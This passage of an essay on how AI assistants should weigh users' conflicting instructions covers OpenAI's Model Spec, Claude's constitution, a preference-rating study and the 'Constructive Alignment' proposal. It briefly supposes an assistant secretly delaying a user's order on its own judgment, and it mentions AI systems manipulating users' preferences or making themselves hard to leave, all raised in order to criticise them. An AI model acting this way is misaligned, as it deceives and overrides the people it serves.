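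This rules out using the decision table to justify secretly delaying an order. Suppose the assistant is 70 per cent sure that a mood prompted Alice's request. If it pretended to forget the order until morning, she might be better off on average, but it would be acting on a decision she hasn't made. If it thinks waiting is best, it should tell her so and explain why, so that she can object or order the food herself.

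The revised Spec also covers what a model remembers about a user. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, a model should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user presents it as one. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays a user's bills automatically should check with the user before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed.

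The bank example fits the decision table well, because a payment to a fraudster is expensive and hard to reverse, while asking a question takes a moment. The rule about one-off requests also helps with Alice. If the assistant orders her a burger on one bad evening, it shouldn't conclude that she has withdrawn her January instruction. But putting explicit instructions ahead of inferred preferences doesn't settle what to do that evening, because both of her messages are explicit.

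Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's position as warning people who are about to do something foolish, then letting them do it. OpenAI said in its earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. It argued that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. That argument is weaker when the standard comes from the user rather than the company, as when Alice asks in advance for a refusal.

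Facilitating human agency is also one of the five values OpenAI organised the new Spec around. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The other values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care, and the five can conflict. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples several principles support the same answer, so the examples teach little about the hard cases. The angry email is one such example, since nearly everyone would want a friend to suggest rereading it. A harder case would be a user who rereads the email, says they are still angry for good reason, and has previously asked the model never to let them send angry emails at night.

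Anthropic takes a somewhat different approach with Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. It also asks Claude to avoid paternalism and moralising and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

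Both companies therefore use reflection as a check on immediate wants, and both leave the final decision to the user in ordinary cases. They differ mainly in that OpenAI gives its models a more definite procedure, in which they raise the consideration, support the person's thinking and then follow the decision, while Anthropic relies more on Claude to judge what a caring and respectful person would do. Users can predict a model more easily when it follows a definite procedure. A model that uses its own judgment may better handle a case that no rule anticipated, such as Alice's conflicting instructions, but it can also more easily mistake its own preferences for hers.

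Neither document shows how the models actually behave. OpenAI acknowledges, as Newsroom America reports, that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### What people say they want and what they reward

An assistant that can't tell why a request changed might fall back on what the person has said they care about in general. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested how well such statements match what people reward in AI replies, using data that other researchers had collected in late 2023 from people living in 35 countries. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that an AI's replies had qualities such as being factual and informative. They then held a median of six conversations each. Each conversation began with up to four models answering the same message, and the participant rated each answer.

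Chen and colleagues analysed seven of the qualities, using 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people. They compared answers to the same message from the same person, so differences between people's questions could not explain the results. Their measures of each quality included one based on features of the text that a computer can calculate, and another based on how strong the other participants generally found each model on that quality.

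People who gave a quality high priority favoured answers from models that others saw as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a text measure of that quality. Features the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were linked to the ratings at least as strongly as these text measures.

People may still know what they want. Someone who asks for informative answers may recognise them well, even if a computer's measure of informativeness doesn't capture what they see. The participants' reasons for their choices also matched the qualities they perceived better than they matched the features the researchers measured. But the results suggest that an assistant will struggle to turn "I care about accuracy" on a settings page into a rule about the text.

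Concrete requests were a better guide. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. Alice's January message contained a general request, "Help me live more healthily", which leaves the assistant to decide what counts as healthy, and a concrete one, "refuse unhealthy food", which describes a situation it can recognise. The study suggests relying more on the concrete request, though a preference about the length of a reply is much simpler than a conflict between health and friendship.

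The data also show that an assistant may learn little about one person from a short history. Participants differed in stable ways, especially over length, but six conversations were too few to estimate those differences well. Information about the individual improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of everyone's choices improved them by 1.11 points. Chen and colleagues also cite a follow-up study of 530 of the participants two years later, in which training a model on a person's own preferences gave only small gains. If an assistant has spoken to Alice half a dozen times, its view of what she "really" wants is probably based mostly on what people in general want. It should hesitate to overrule something she has told it directly on that basis.

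The study can't show whether the stated priorities or the ratings should count for more. A person who says they want facts but rates longer answers higher may be using length as a shortcut for judging how informative an answer is, which would be a bias. They may also simply enjoy long answers. An assistant could show the person a long answer and a short one, tell them that both contain the same information, and ask which they prefer. If they still prefer the long one, the assistant has less reason to call the preference a mistake.

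### Governing how preferences change

These approaches all deal with one request at a time, but an assistant that talks to Alice every day for years will also affect what she asks for later. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that developers govern this influence directly. It describes four layers of preferences: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Alice wants a burger tonight, plans to eat vegetables this week, sees herself as someone who keeps her resolutions, and values both health and friendship. The layers can conflict, and conversations with an AI can change any of them.

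Under the proposal, the AI tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change the person. The proposal treats the AI's actions separately from the design of the interaction, because designers can influence people too. If an app shows Alice pictures of burgers at six every evening, the problem may be the app's layout, in which case retraining the assistant would not fix it.

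*Constructive Alignment* describes five principles, which it calls meta-preferences:

- **Inner coherence.** The AI should avoid creating lasting conflict between the layers.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At a chosen later time, the person should not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence.** The AI should not move the person's preferences too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
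- **Epistemic integrity.** The person's factual errors should not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the AI is about what someone wants, the more it should protect their future choices.

Empowerment is a useful guide in Alice's case. If the assistant is unsure whether her values have changed, it can order one dinner without setting up a weekly delivery or deleting her January instruction. She can then still keep or drop that instruction next week, whether or not her values have changed.

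The limit on influence is harder to get right. In simplified form, it requires

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B,

where Δ_t is the distance at time t between the person's average expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline, and B is the influence budget. A further limit caps Δ_t at each moment.

Suppose an assistant teaches Alice to cook, and her liking for it rises from 3 to 4 on a ten-point scale and stays there. Without the assistant, it would have stayed at 3. The distance between the two ratings is 1 every week, and the weekly distances add up. The assistant therefore uses up a budget of 20 in 20 weeks, although Alice changed only once and is happy with the result. Over a long enough period, almost any lasting help would exceed the budget.

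The formula can also miss serious harm. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to turn a political moderate, at 0, into an extremist at −5 or at +5. Her expected position is still 0, the same as without the assistant, so the formula gives an influence of zero. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes, not just the averages, would fix this.

The formula for epistemic integrity has a different problem. It requires that a person's expected error about anything that shapes their preferences never increase from one step to the next, whatever the cause. If Alice is about to read the false article, an assistant that leaves her alone would break this rule. To comply, it might have to supervise her reading. *Constructive Alignment* states a weaker requirement in words, saying that a system should at least not make such errors worse. The formula would match that aim better if it compared Alice's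 expected error with what it would have been without the assistant.

These early formulas are presented as a starting point. A deeper objection is that the proposal gives the AI, or the company behind it, too much say over who people become. The principle of inner coherence shows why. When Alice's health and her friendships conflict, the assistant could help her find healthier ways to see her friends, or it could gradually make her care less about her health or her friends. Both would count as greater coherence, even though someone may be right to remain torn between two things that matter.

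The choice of baseline gives developers similar power. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing an educational AI with a human tutor, which would allow far more influence than comparing it with no AI. It also says that a baseline of no intervention can be too restrictive for someone with an addiction, who may need help to change. That is sensible, but somebody has to decide which of Alice's preferences resemble an addiction and which are merely unwise. *Constructive Alignment* says that this and the size of each limit are moral choices that cannot be settled by its mathematics.

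Its best reply is that AI systems shape people's preferences anyway. If developers set no limits, the systems will shape preferences in whatever way training happens to reward, as happened with Bob. An objective acceptable to every one of a person's selves would often make the AI avoid all influence, which would also rule out useful help.

This reply justifies limits on what an AI may do to people more than it justifies goals for what they should become. A company needs a theory of the good life to decide that Alice would be a better person with fewer conflicting desires, but not to stop its assistant from spreading false beliefs or making itself hard to leave. When an AI is meant to influence someone in a particular direction, as a tutor or personal trainer does, the person can choose the direction. Alice could allow her assistant to encourage her to cook and remind her about her health,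 but not to try to change how much she cares about her friends. She should be able to see what it has been encouraging and change those terms later, after it checks for errors and passing moods as it would with any other important request.
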